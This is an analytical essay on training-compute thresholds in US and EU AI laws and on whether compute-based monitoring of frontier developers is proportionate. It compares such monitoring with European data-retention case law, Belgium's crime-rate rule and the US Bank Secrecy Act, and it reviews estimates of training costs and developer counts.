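# Training-compute thresholds as a way of confining surveillance to frontier AI developers

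## What a training-compute threshold is and who could reach one

A training-compute threshold is an amount of computation, set in a law or proposal, above which the developer of an AI model takes on extra duties. The best-known threshold is 10^26 operations. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have adopted such thresholds to regulate the most capable AI systems without regulating everyone who trains a model.

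Training-compute thresholds also figure in an argument about surveillance. Overseeing AI through computing power requires knowing who uses large amounts of it, how much they use and for what. A state that gathers these records, or has companies gather them, is carrying out a kind of surveillance ("compute surveillance"). Its defenders answer that a high threshold confines the intrusion to a handful of companies. Whether it does depends first on what the threshold measures and how much it costs to reach.

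### Training and how to count it

An AI model of the kind these laws address is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed structure. In training, a computer uses arithmetic to run large amounts of text, images or other data through the model and adjust the parameters a little at a time so that the output improves. A single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, such as an addition or multiplication, is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it.

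That total is easy to confuse with a speed, because chip makers rate their products in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the difference with Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second. Running for a week, it performs about 1.9×10^20 FLOP. At that rate, it would need about ten thousand years to reach 10^26. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, also confuses the two. It defines FLOPs as operations "per second", though the thresholds it discusses are all totals.

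The difference matters legally because a threshold on total compute applies to a training run, however long it takes, whereas a threshold on computing speed applies to the possession of equipment. US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, contained both kinds. Heim and Koessler point out that, besides its 10^26-operation rule for models, the order required reports on computing clusters above a set capacity per second, which might be training models or only running finished ones.

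Nobody tallies the operations one by one. For the usual kind of language model, engineers estimate the total with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a unit of text, typically a short word or a piece of a longer one. The six comes from the mechanics of training. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how each parameter ought to change takes about four more. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens therefore comes to 6 × 10^12 × 1.7×10^13, or about 1.02×10^26, just past the American line. With 8 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens the answer is about 10^23, a thousandth as much. (Some designs use only a part of their parameters on each token, and then only the active part goes into the formula.)

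Since a developer chooses both inputs before training starts, it can roughly estimate a model's training compute in advance. Heim and Koessler list this among the main advantages of using compute for regulation. They add that compute correlates with what a model can do, that a developer who cuts compute to escape a rule will generally end up with a weaker model, and that an outside party such as a cloud company can check how much was used. They concede that there is no standard way to measure it, but think the details are not critical while the compute of the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. That seems right for a model far above or below a threshold, but when a model is within a few per cent of one, details such as which stages of training count could determine whether the rule applies.

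Heim and Koessler call compute an imperfect proxy for danger. They recommend using it as a first filter to pick out models for a closer look, then choosing safeguards based on better evidence, such as tests of what the model can do. They also note that compute tracks cost. A threshold in FLOP is therefore roughly a threshold in dollars, and the argument for confining surveillance to frontier developers depends on this.

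### What it costs to cross a line

Developers either buy chips or rent them from cloud providers, which run data centres and charge by the chip-hour (one chip for one hour). Rental prices are a convenient way to convert a number of FLOP into a cost.

If each chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second, a training run of 10^26 operations takes 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. A developer with 100,000 chips would finish in 29 days. The assumed speed is about 40 per cent of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip. Chips lose the rest while waiting for data and for other chips.

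At $2 an hour, the bill is about $140 million. The H100 stood at $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which brings the bill to about $205 million. For mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put completed rentals at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price at $3.53, so the same run would have cost between $190 million and $245 million. The market is also unsettled. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply. The costs below are accurate to perhaps a factor of two.

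| Training compute | Chip-hours | Chips needed to finish in 29 days | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $2.95 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 69 million | 100,000 | $140 million | $205 million |
| 10^25 | 6.9 million | 10,000 | $14 million | $20.5 million |
| 10^24 | 690,000 | 1,000 | $1.4 million | $2.05 million |
| 10^23 | 69,000 | 100 | $140,000 | $205,000 |

Each successive row of the table is within reach of more kinds of developer. Large technology companies, the best-funded AI laboratories and some governments can afford to spend $200 million on one training run. A start-up with serious venture capital can afford $20 million. Mid-sized firms and universities with a large grant can afford $2 million, and almost any organisation with a research budget can afford $205,000, as can some private individuals. A developer could reach the last row without a data centre, because a single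 server with eight chips, running for a year, supplies 8 × 8,760 = 70,080 chip-hours, which comes to almost exactly 10^23 FLOP. Some proposals would set the threshold far below 10^26 FLOP, where many more developers could reach it.

These costs cover only the final run, not staff, data, failed attempts or the smaller experiments that come before it, so a developer starting from nothing would pay considerably more. Newer chips do not necessarily make the run cheaper. Nvidia's B200 rented for $9.52 an hour in the same week of November, a little over three times the price of an H100, so it lowers the cost only if the developer gets more than three times as much useful work out of it.

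### The lines now in law

Executive Order 14110 is no longer in force, but three American states use its threshold of 10^26 operations. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), known as SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, all define a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Hochul signed New York's original bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that bring it into line with SB 53. Illinois followed in July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the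 Bar on Frontier AI* identifies its annual independent audit as the notable difference from the other two laws.

| Law | Line | Status in December 2026 | What a developer above the line must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 | Tell the federal government of current or planned training; report how it protects the model's weights; share results of tests that simulate attack or misuse |
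| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force | Notify the European Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; maintain cybersecurity |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days. With revenue above $500 million: also publish and follow a safety framework |
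| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Publish a transparency report; report incidents within 72 hours. With revenue above $500 million: also publish and follow a safety framework, and file a disclosure statement with the state |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Publish a transparency report; report incidents within 72 hours. With revenue above $500 million: also file a disclosure statement from 2027, and from 2028 publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit |

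The state laws distinguish a "frontier developer", which has trained or begun to train a model above the compute threshold, from a "large frontier developer", which also had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, including its affiliates' revenue. CSIS describes SB 53 as covering only large frontier developers, but its text requires any frontier developer to publish a transparency report and report incidents. The difference may be small in practice, because the New York and Illinois penalties for failing to publish or report apply only to large developers. New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models.

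A company that only uses a finished model, or only rents out servers, has not trained a model, so it is not a frontier developer in any of the three states. The California Legislature says in the act's opening findings that it set a high threshold to follow the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also acknowledges there that smaller companies' models may one day pose a catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be needed.

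In European law, by contrast, passing 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks (Rijo 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). The Commission's AI Office can also designate a model that falls below this threshold. A second, lower threshold gets less attention. Under Commission guidelines of July 2025, a model that generates text, images or video counts as general-purpose from 10^23 FLOP upward, and its provider must produce technical documentation and a copyright policy. Those duties are light, but the eight-chip server could perform 10^23 FLOP in a year, so European law already attaches some obligation to an amount of compute that a small firm can buy.

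It is harder to establish how many developers have crossed these lines than how much crossing them costs. CSIS, relying on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, reports three models above 10^26 as of May 2026 (Grok 3 and Grok 4 from xAI, and GPT-4.5 from OpenAI) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Rijo cites an earlier Epoch AI count, from June 2025, of 33 models at or above 10^25, made by 12 developers. The later total is smaller even though a model that has crossed the line stays across it, so the two counts presumably draw on different lists. Both also omit models whose compute outsiders cannot estimate, since developers often don't disclose the size of their training runs. CSIS's list is therefore too incomplete to support its inference that the state laws would in practice reach only xAI and OpenAI. It is safer to conclude that at least about a dozen developers had passed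 10^25 by the middle of 2025 and that a smaller number have passed 10^26.

Little of this is yet surveillance in the ordinary sense. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and the developer itself supplies the information. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, went further. According to CSIS, it would have required operators of computing clusters to know who their customers were. Compute surveillance proper begins with measures like this, in which someone other than the developer keeps records that the state can obtain.

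Courts in Europe, Canada and elsewhere judge this kind of surveillance by a proportionality test, which usually has four steps. The measure must pursue a legitimate aim, and preventing catastrophic harm plainly qualifies. It must be suitable, meaning that it can advance that aim; a rule based on compute would fail here if compute had little to do with danger. It must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive measure would achieve as much. Finally, the court weighs the measure's benefit against its harm to people's rights, and may strike down even a suitable and necessary measure if the harm is too great. A high threshold helps mainly with necessity and the final weighing, because it should mean that the state watches few people. It may weaken the case for suitability if it exempts someone dangerous.

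## Targeted and bulk surveillance, and which of them a threshold resembles

In targeted surveillance, a rule fixes in advance whose records the state will collect, or which activities it will record, using a criterion tied to the purpose. An order to log one suspect's calls is an example. In bulk surveillance, the state collects records on everyone in some population and decides only later which ones to examine. A law that makes phone companies keep a year of everybody's call records in case the police want some of them is bulk surveillance, even if the police end up looking at very few.

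Under European law, strict rules on access to stored records cannot justify a law that stores too much. The Court of Justice of the European Union held this in *G.D. v Commissioner of An Garda Síochána* (2022), which arose from the appeal of a man serving a life sentence for murder in Ireland. The trial court had admitted records of phone calls and locations, which existed because a 2011 Irish law required every phone company to keep them on every customer for two years. Ireland defended the law by pointing to its controls on police access. The Court answered that keeping the records and looking at them are separate intrusions, and that each needs its own justification.

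The Court calls this kind of bulk collection "general and indiscriminate" retention. It covers practically the whole population, including people without even a remote link to the crimes the state wants to fight. The Court annulled the EU's data-retention directive in 2014 partly because it was this broad, as the European Court of Human Rights recounts in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*.

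A few exemptions do little to make bulk surveillance targeted. *Targeted Retention of Communications Metadata* (Robinson, 2023) describes a German law that exempted email and the communications of about 1,300 social and religious bodies, and limited the retention of location data to four weeks. The Court considered the exemptions negligible and rejected the law. A high compute threshold exempts nearly everyone and covers only a few, so its defenders can plausibly call it targeted.

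### Persons, places and activities

Targeting by person is the familiar form. The Court's examples in *G.D.* include people under investigation and people with earlier convictions for serious crime who are likely to reoffend. A state may also target a place, keeping the records of everyone who uses a phone in a district with a lot of serious crime, or in an airport, station or port, without a suspect or any particular sign that someone is planning a crime there. The Court accepts this even though nearly all the people recorded will be innocent.

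Targeting by activity covers anyone who does a specified thing, wherever they are and whatever their history. A rule that shops must record purchases of explosive ingredients works this way, and so does a compute threshold. Developers in effect select themselves by starting a large enough training run, and they can avoid selection by training a smaller model. The Court did not discuss activities as a separate category, but it allowed that "other objective and non-discriminatory criteria" might be used. It left national legislatures to choose those criteria, provided they do not use them to reintroduce general retention.

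Activities are harder to target than people or places in that the targets are not known in advance. The police know a suspect's name or an airport's boundaries before they collect anything, but they cannot know who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations unless somebody has been counting. That count may include cloud customers who never come near the threshold.

### The European test, applied to a FLOP line

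The Court of Justice of the European Union developed its test for targeted data retention over three judgments. *Tele2 Sverige* (2016) required such laws to rest on objective evidence that identifies people whose data are likely to reveal a link with serious crime. *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) set out how a state may target by person and by place, and *G.D.* restated the whole test. The targeting criterion must be objective and non-discriminatory, and it must connect the records with the aim, at least indirectly. The measure may go no further than strictly necessary in whom it covers, what it records and how long it lasts, and the law must set out clear rules and safeguards against abuse.

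The judges were writing about phone and internet records, which can show where people sleep and whom they talk to. Applying their reasoning to computing power is an analogy, and a court would probably be less concerned about a record of a company's chip-hours.

A FLOP line does well on objectivity, since anyone who uses the same counting rule should get much the same number. It also does well on discrimination. The Court reasoned that an average crime rate has nothing to do with any potentially discriminatory factor, and the same is true of a count of arithmetic operations. (The line does treat rich developers differently from poor ones, but that is hardly the kind of discrimination the Court had in mind.)

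The connection with the aim is less secure. Training compute is only correlated with what a model can do, which in turn is only correlated with the harm that results, whereas a crime rate measures harms that have already happened in the place the state wants to watch. But a district's crime rate is almost no evidence about any particular resident, while every developer above a FLOP line is doing what worries the legislature. The Court accepts an indirect link and does not require specific signs of crime, so correlation is probably enough for a FLOP line to pass this part of the test. The legislature would still need evidence that the correlation holds at the threshold it chose.

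A compute threshold resembles targeted retention least in its duration. The Court requires targeted retention to run for a limited period, renewable if the need persists. It also held that the areas a state selects "may and, where appropriate, must be amended" when the circumstances that justified selecting them change. A threshold fixed in a statute with no expiry date and no review would satisfy neither requirement, however well the legislature chose it.

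A government might try to avoid the test by invoking national security, for which the Court allows even general retention. The threat must be genuine and either present or foreseeable, the order must be temporary, and a court or an independent body must be able to review it. The Court distinguishes such a threat from the general and permanent risk of serious crime. A standing worry that someone may one day train a catastrophic model looks more like the general risk, but intelligence that a particular group is preparing to do so might qualify as a threat. Even then, the police could not use records gathered under the order to investigate crime, even serious crime.

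### Belgium's crime-rate line

An objective criterion can still cover almost everyone, as Belgium's attempt to follow the Court's guidance illustrates. The Belgian Constitutional Court annulled data-retention laws in 2015 and 2021, according to *Data Retention Rules in Belgium* (2024) by EuroISPA, the internet providers' trade association. In July 2022 parliament passed a new law that uses a crime-rate threshold. Phone and internet companies must now keep traffic and location records for any judicial district with at least three offences a year per 1,000 inhabitants, averaged over the previous three years and counting only offences on a statutory list (Belgian Constitutional Court, 2024). They keep the records for six months where the rate is three or four, nine months where it is five or six, and twelve months where it is seven or more.

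The law tends to include areas rather than exempt them. If a district falls below three, the law applies the same test to each police zone inside it, which can bring in a violent town in a quiet district, but it has no similar way to exempt a quiet town in a violent district. It also covers zones under a high terrorist threat and a long list of sensitive places, including railway stations, hospitals, motorways, town halls, embassies and border municipalities. The justice minister told parliament that these sensitive places alone would make up about 30 per cent of the country.

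The critics' figures for the crime-rate rule come from *“Targeted” Data Retention*, which Patrick Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament, published while the law was still a draft. Using police data for 2018 to 2020, Breyer calculated that every judicial district exceeded the threshold, with a national average of 11 offences per 1,000 inhabitants. Robinson reports that Eupen had the lowest rate, 5.5, and that every other district had a rate of at least seven, which would mean twelve months of storage almost everywhere.

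Breyer's page gives the average of 11 as a rate "per three years" but describes the method as using yearly averages. The figures seem more likely to be yearly, in which case every district qualifies. If they were three-year totals, the national rate would be about 3.7 a year, still above the threshold, but Eupen's would be about 1.8 and the district as a whole would not qualify. Breyer also had to judge which of more than a thousand police categories of crime the law would count. A more reliable figure would be the share of the country under retention, which the law requires ministers to report every year.

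The government did not rule out total coverage. It conceded in the draft law that retention might turn out "targeted in its approach but generalised in its consequences", in a passage quoted by EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups. EDRi replied that this would contradict the meaning of "targeted", and asked for a higher crime threshold. Belgium had set its threshold well below the average crime rate. Breyer cites a former EU judge, Vilenas Vadapalas, who had advised that even a rule covering every area with above-average crime would go too far under the case law.

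The Constitutional Court upheld the geographic rules in September 2024. It accepted that they might cover the whole territory in some circumstances, but held that this would not turn them into general retention. It reasoned that Parliament had not aimed at total coverage, which would result only from applying an objective criterion, the crime statistics. A year earlier, Robinson had written that only "a heavy dose of sophistry" could make a regime with near-total coverage targeted, because it turns the exception into the rule. Robinson's reading seems closer to the position of the Court of Justice, which has said repeatedly that retention must remain the exception and, in *G.D.*, expressly ruled out using a new criterion to reinstate general retention.

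The Court of Justice may not settle the disagreement soon. The Belgian judges referred other parts of the 2022 law to it, but their questions, reproduced in EUR-Lex's *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Cour constitutionnelle (Belgium)* (2025), concern records that companies keep to fight fraud and protect their networks, and none concerns crime rates. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose advice does not bind the Court, gave an opinion in September 2026, summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026). Szpunar found that several of the rules broke EU law. He also suggested that a state might lawfully order general retention if companies kept the categories of data in watertight separation, so that nobody could combine them into a picture of a person's life. If the Court agrees, the distinction between targeted and bulk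 collection will matter somewhat less in Europe, and the technical details of storage will matter more.

The Belgian case shows that a criterion can be objective without being narrow. "Three offences per 1,000 inhabitants" is equally objective whether it selects one district or all of them. Likewise, compute thresholds of 10^23 and 10^26 operations are equally objective, but far fewer developers can reach the higher one. How narrow a threshold is depends on how many developers it covers, so anyone who defends one as targeted has to give the current number and keep checking it.

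### The American $10,000 line

The American rule on large cash transactions resembles a compute threshold more closely than the Belgian number does, because it selects an activity rather than places. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and the Treasury's regulations, banks must report domestic cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. The Act set a separate threshold of $5,000 for cash that people carried into or out of the country. Reason's *Money* (1976) explains that these travellers had to report who they were, how much they had and, if they were carrying it for somebody else, that person's name, address and business.

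Bankers and others challenged the Act under the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches and seizures. A lower court upheld the rules on record-keeping and foreign transactions but blocked those requiring domestic reports. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the US Supreme Court upheld the domestic reporting rules as well, by six votes to three.

Only four justices in that majority supported the rule without reservation. Justice Powell, joined by Justice Blackmun, wrote separately that a significant extension of the reporting requirements would raise difficult constitutional questions, because financial dealings can reveal a good deal about a person's activities and beliefs. The rule was therefore acceptable to the Court partly because its reporting threshold was high.

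Like a compute threshold, the $10,000 threshold is only correlated with what it is meant to detect. Many people who deposit that much in cash earned it legally, for example by running a restaurant. In a case about tax summonses the following year, the US Supreme Court observed that Congress considered large transactions so likely to help the tax authorities that it required banks to report them. Banks had to do so even if nobody had shown that the depositor was evading tax.

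The $10,000 figure was still in place in 2025. American prices had risen more than sixfold since *Shultz* in 1974, so $10,000 bought roughly what $1,500 had bought then, and the rule covered transactions that the justices would have thought quite ordinary. Powell had warned against extending the requirement, but inflation extended it considerably without any official decision. A compute threshold could drift in a similar way if training becomes cheaper or developers' budgets grow.

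### When a duty on a few firms is surveillance

One objection to comparing a large AI company with a Belgian phone subscriber is that governments routinely require big firms to disclose information. Companies publish accounts, report industrial accidents and submit to safety inspections, and few people would call that surveillance. On this view, a law that places duties on a dozen wealthy developers is ordinary regulation, and the case law on phone records is irrelevant.

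For many of the duties now in force, the objection is right. When California requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework, the developer writes about its own conduct, everyone can read the document, and the state learns nothing about anybody else. The same is true of transparency reports, and largely true of the notice that a developer sends the European Commission. Companies have some claim to confidentiality. The EU directive behind the data-retention cases, for instance, protects the legitimate interests of corporate subscribers as well as those of individuals. But trade secrets are a different concern from a person's private life, and courts and legislators can deal with them in the usual ways, such as letting firms black out sensitive passages.

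The objection fails when a firm has to keep or hand over records about other people. If a customer-identification rule like the one in California's vetoed SB 1047 also required firms to give the records to the state, it would be surveillance of the customers. The number of firms bound by the rule is then a poor guide to how many people it surveils. Belgium's law binds phone and internet companies, but the records are about their users. Similarly, a rule that bound only five cloud companies could produce records on every business and researcher that rented chips from them.

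The challengers in *Shultz* made a version of this argument. According to the US Supreme Court's summary of the case, they contended that a bank required to keep records acts as an agent of the government, and so seizes its customers' records on the government's behalf. The argument did not overturn the American rules. A similar idea has prevailed in Europe, where the Court of Justice treats a duty on private companies to retain data as an intrusion in itself, even before any official asks to see the data.

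The seriousness of the intrusion depends on what the records contain. In *G.D.* the Court had no objection to laws that make shops check the identity of anyone buying a prepaid SIM card, and it allows states to require general retention of customers' identities even to fight minor crime. By analogy, a rule that made cloud companies record only their customers' names would be fairly easy to justify. If the rule also made them record how much computing each customer used, when, and for what, the records would be closer to the traffic data that the Court strictly protects.

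Some duties fall between regulation and surveillance. A developer that files a confidential incident report with a state is reporting on itself, much as a taxpayer does, which in most cases is regulation. But if the incident began with a user who tried to misuse the model, the report could also identify the user and include their requests. A high compute threshold limits how many developers must file such reports, but those developers are likely to have a great many users.

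## The argument that exempting nearly everyone makes monitoring proportionate

A state that collects records on large users of computing power can answer the charge of bulk surveillance by pointing out how few such users there are. Written out in full, this answer (the "argument from exemption") has four premises:

1. Nearly all users of computing power fall below the threshold.
2. The grave risks come from the developers above it.
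3. The state can apply the threshold without watching anyone below it.
4. All of this will stay true for as long as the rule is in force.

The conclusion is that the intrusion is narrow enough to be proportionate.

The argument works only if some threshold exempts nearly everyone and still covers the dangerous developers. Extreme thresholds meet only one of these conditions. A threshold of 10^30 operations would currently exempt everyone, including anyone dangerous, and a threshold of zero would cover every dangerous developer but exempt nobody.

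### From regulatory burden to privacy

Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, come closest to basing the argument on privacy. Their first recommendation for limiting the harms of compute governance is to exclude small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up about 1 in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, and less than 1 per cent even of the most advanced chips, so rules aimed at them would leave nearly all computing unaffected. Executive Order 14110 had proposed that cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers who bought enough computing to train a model with 10^26 operations. Sastry and colleagues argue that checks on direct buyers of such large amounts would place almost no burden on consumers' privacy. The checks could also rely on information that is already available,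 such as chip-hours, the type of chip and how the chips are networked.

Other defenders of thresholds start from the cost of compliance. Heim and Koessler point out that a high threshold puts this cost on the developers with the most money and spares start-ups and academic researchers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, makes the same case. Neither work is mainly about what the state learns about anybody, so using their reasoning to defend surveillance extends it, and some of it doesn't apply there.

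The burden of a regulation depends on a company's resources. A reporting duty that would bankrupt a start-up is a trivial expense for a company with $500 million in revenue, which is a good reason to put the duty on the larger company. But being rich doesn't make a person's records any less private, so the wealth of those above the threshold doesn't help show that monitoring them is a proportionate intrusion on privacy.

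The number of firms that have to file something is also a different measure from the number of people who appear in the files, which is what matters for privacy. Heim and Koessler are generally reluctant to let compute alone settle which safeguards a law requires, but they make an exception for identity checks by large cloud companies, because the duty would fall on only a handful of firms. That answers the worry about burden but leaves open how many customers those firms would have to identify.

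### What each premise contributes

The claim that the grave risks lie above the threshold matters most for necessity. If it is true, a state would learn little more about those risks by watching everyone than by watching a few developers, so the wider measure would be unnecessary. The same claim also matters at the final step, where a court weighs the benefit of monitoring against the burden on people's rights. The argument that this burden is small relies on nearly everyone being below the threshold and on nobody below it being watched. Both steps also rely on the premise about time, because a court that upholds a rule covering ten firms has not thereby approved one that covers hundreds, even if the threshold in the statute is the same.

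Necessity also requires that no milder measure would work as well. One alternative is to test the models themselves, since a model's capabilities are better evidence of danger than its training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* argues that testing can't replace a threshold because evaluators have no standard method, need far more access to a model than developers like to give, and can't test a model before it exists. A state that relied on tests alone would also have to inspect many harmless models to find the dangerous ones. Cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing, and these records reveal much less about a customer than an inspection of its model would. The defenders of thresholds therefore have a better case than those who would rely on testing instead.

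Their case is weaker against self-reporting, on which the laws in California, New York and Illinois rely. If developers truthfully report their own large training runs, the state has little need for anyone else's records. The defenders can reply that the state needs something to check the reports against to know whether they're truthful, but that supports a power to check a particular developer more than continuous collection. Liability after the event is another milder measure, and Sastry and colleagues accept that it's often the better one. They would reserve compute controls for harms too large for anyone to pay for afterwards.

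Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. A law that let the police read every newspaper editor's letters would also exempt nearly everyone, but it would still be intolerable because of what the police could do to the few people it covered. The argument from exemption is about how many people the state watches, and a court will also want to know how closely it watches them and what it does with the records. Sastry and colleagues treat safeguards as a separate requirement. They suggest statutory limits on what regulators may ask for and from whom, along with judicial review, internal inspectors and public reports.

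The reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in the *Federal Register* (2024) would have required a lot of information from a few companies. Every quarter, they would have had to tell the department which large models they were training or planned to train in the next six months, how they protected the weights, and how the models had performed in safety tests. A company that no longer met the criteria would have had to keep filing until it had sent seven quarterly reports with nothing new in them, which takes 21 months.

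The department promised to keep the information confidential. But it wanted the information partly for industrial policy, to decide whether the government should stimulate the development of such models and to make sure that military suppliers could get them. The danger of large models may justify collecting information about that danger, but it doesn't justify collecting information to help military suppliers.

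The argument also rests on the assumption that the monitoring works. A developer with 100,000 H100 chips can finish a run of 10^26 operations in about a month, so a report on the previous quarter could easily arrive after the model was complete. The six-month look-ahead in the American proposal would have solved this if developers were candid about their plans. An official would then have had to recognise a dangerous plan on paper and, because the proposed rule only collected information, find some other legal power to act on it. Monitoring that leads to no action reduces privacy without any benefit to justify it, however few people it covers.

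### How many developers are above the line

The usually cited count of 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, from 12 developers, comes from a list Epoch AI compiled in mid-2025. The developers are Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Inflection, ByteDance, Huawei, Z.ai and the oil company Saudi Aramco.

Much of the list is informed guesswork. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, and ten as speculative. Where a language model's developer had published too little, Epoch AI usually estimated training compute from the model's scores on standard tests. For models whose training compute was already known, this method was off by an average factor of 2.2. Epoch AI also names 22 models that it believes fall below 10^25 but can't confidently rule out.

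Above 10^26, the uncertainty affects which companies appear on the list. The mid-2025 list has two models there, xAI's Grok 3 at 4.6×10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5×10^26. It puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 below the line, at 6.4×10^25. In May 2026 CSIS, also using Epoch AI's estimates, reported three models above the line: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 had been added and Claude Opus 4 had been dropped, presumably because the estimates had changed, since both models had finished training long before. An outsider relying on these figures would have concluded in mid-2025 that the state laws covered Anthropic but not OpenAI, and in May 2026 that they covered OpenAI but not Anthropic.

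The true number of developers above 10^26 operations is almost certainly higher than two. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26. It also estimated that training compute for leading language models was growing roughly fivefold a year. If growth has continued at close to that pace, other developers have passed Grok 4 without disclosing it. They have the equipment to do so. The largest known AI data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At 4×10^14 useful operations per second for each H100, it could perform 10^26 operations in about four days. A fair guess is that all five developers whose chip use Epoch AI tracks (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, now SpaceXAI) have passed 10^26, possibly along with a few others.

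According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Commerce Department estimated in 2024 that between zero and 15 companies had models or computing clusters that might meet its reporting criteria, all of them well-resourced technology companies. The upper figure allows for cluster owners as well as model developers. Under the executive order, a cluster qualified if it met conditions on networking and location and could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100s at peak speed.

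The European Commission refers to "the small number of providers of the most advanced models" and gives no figure. That number has probably grown. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the following months. The disclosure statements that New York will require from January 2027 should give the first firm count of large developers above 10^26.

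| Threshold | Date | Models | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | May 2025 | At least 324 | Not counted |
| 10^25 | Mid-2025 | 33, with 22 more possible | 12 |
| 10^26 | Mid-2025 | 2 | xAI and Anthropic |
| 10^26 | May 2026 | 3 | xAI and OpenAI |
| 10^26, or a very large cluster | September 2024 | Not counted | 0 to 15 companies |

These numbers are far smaller than the number of people who rent computing power. Cloud companies don't publish customer counts on a common basis, but a rough comparison is enough. Suppose that 30 developers are above 10^26, which is surely too many. The threshold would cover at least 1 per cent of cloud customers only if there were 3,000 or fewer in the world, and the large providers serve far more than that. If there were a million, it would cover 0.003 per cent. Nearly everyone is exempt, and the errors in Epoch AI's estimates are too small to change that.

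The wide margin is also a weakness, because much lower thresholds would pass the same test. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a figure of at least 324 models above 10^23 and projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027. Even if the real number above 10^23 were ten times as large and every model came from a different developer, those 3,240 developers would make up about a third of 1 per cent of a million customers. A government could set its threshold at 10^23, bring in universities and small firms, and still say truthfully that it had exempted more than 99 per cent of users. The percentage is high at either threshold because most cloud customers run websites and databases and would never train a large model. As in Belgium, how narrow the line is depends on how many developers it covers and what kind of organisations they are.

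Sastry and colleagues were a little too confident when they wrote that only large companies, and no university laboratory or start-up, would operate at 10^26. A year later, the first model that Epoch AI put above that level came from xAI, a company less than two years old. Mistral and Inflection were also start-ups when they reached 10^25. A compute threshold excludes developers without a great deal of money, whatever kind of organisation they are.

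The cost may also have been higher than Sastry and colleagues suggested. They put the cost of 10^26 operations at $100 million or more, but the calculation in their footnote uses GPT-4's training compute, which was only a fifth of 10^26 operations. At the same chip speed and price, a run of 10^26 would have cost about $520 million. At late-2026 rental prices, it costs less than half that amount.

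### Whether the danger is above the line

Heim and Koessler describe the link between compute and danger as a chain of three correlations. More training compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of how far its predictions are from the right answers. Researchers have measured this relationship over many orders of magnitude and call the resulting formulas scaling laws. A model with a lower loss can usually do more. A model that can do more is usually more dangerous, because people can misuse it for worse purposes and will rely on it for more important things.

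Training compute is a better guide to a model's loss than to its abilities, and a better guide to its abilities than to the risk it poses. Loss falls smoothly as compute rises, but abilities can seem to appear suddenly. Versions of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could do almost no arithmetic until training compute reached about 2×10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped. Risk depends on much besides ability, including how many people want to do harm and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk".

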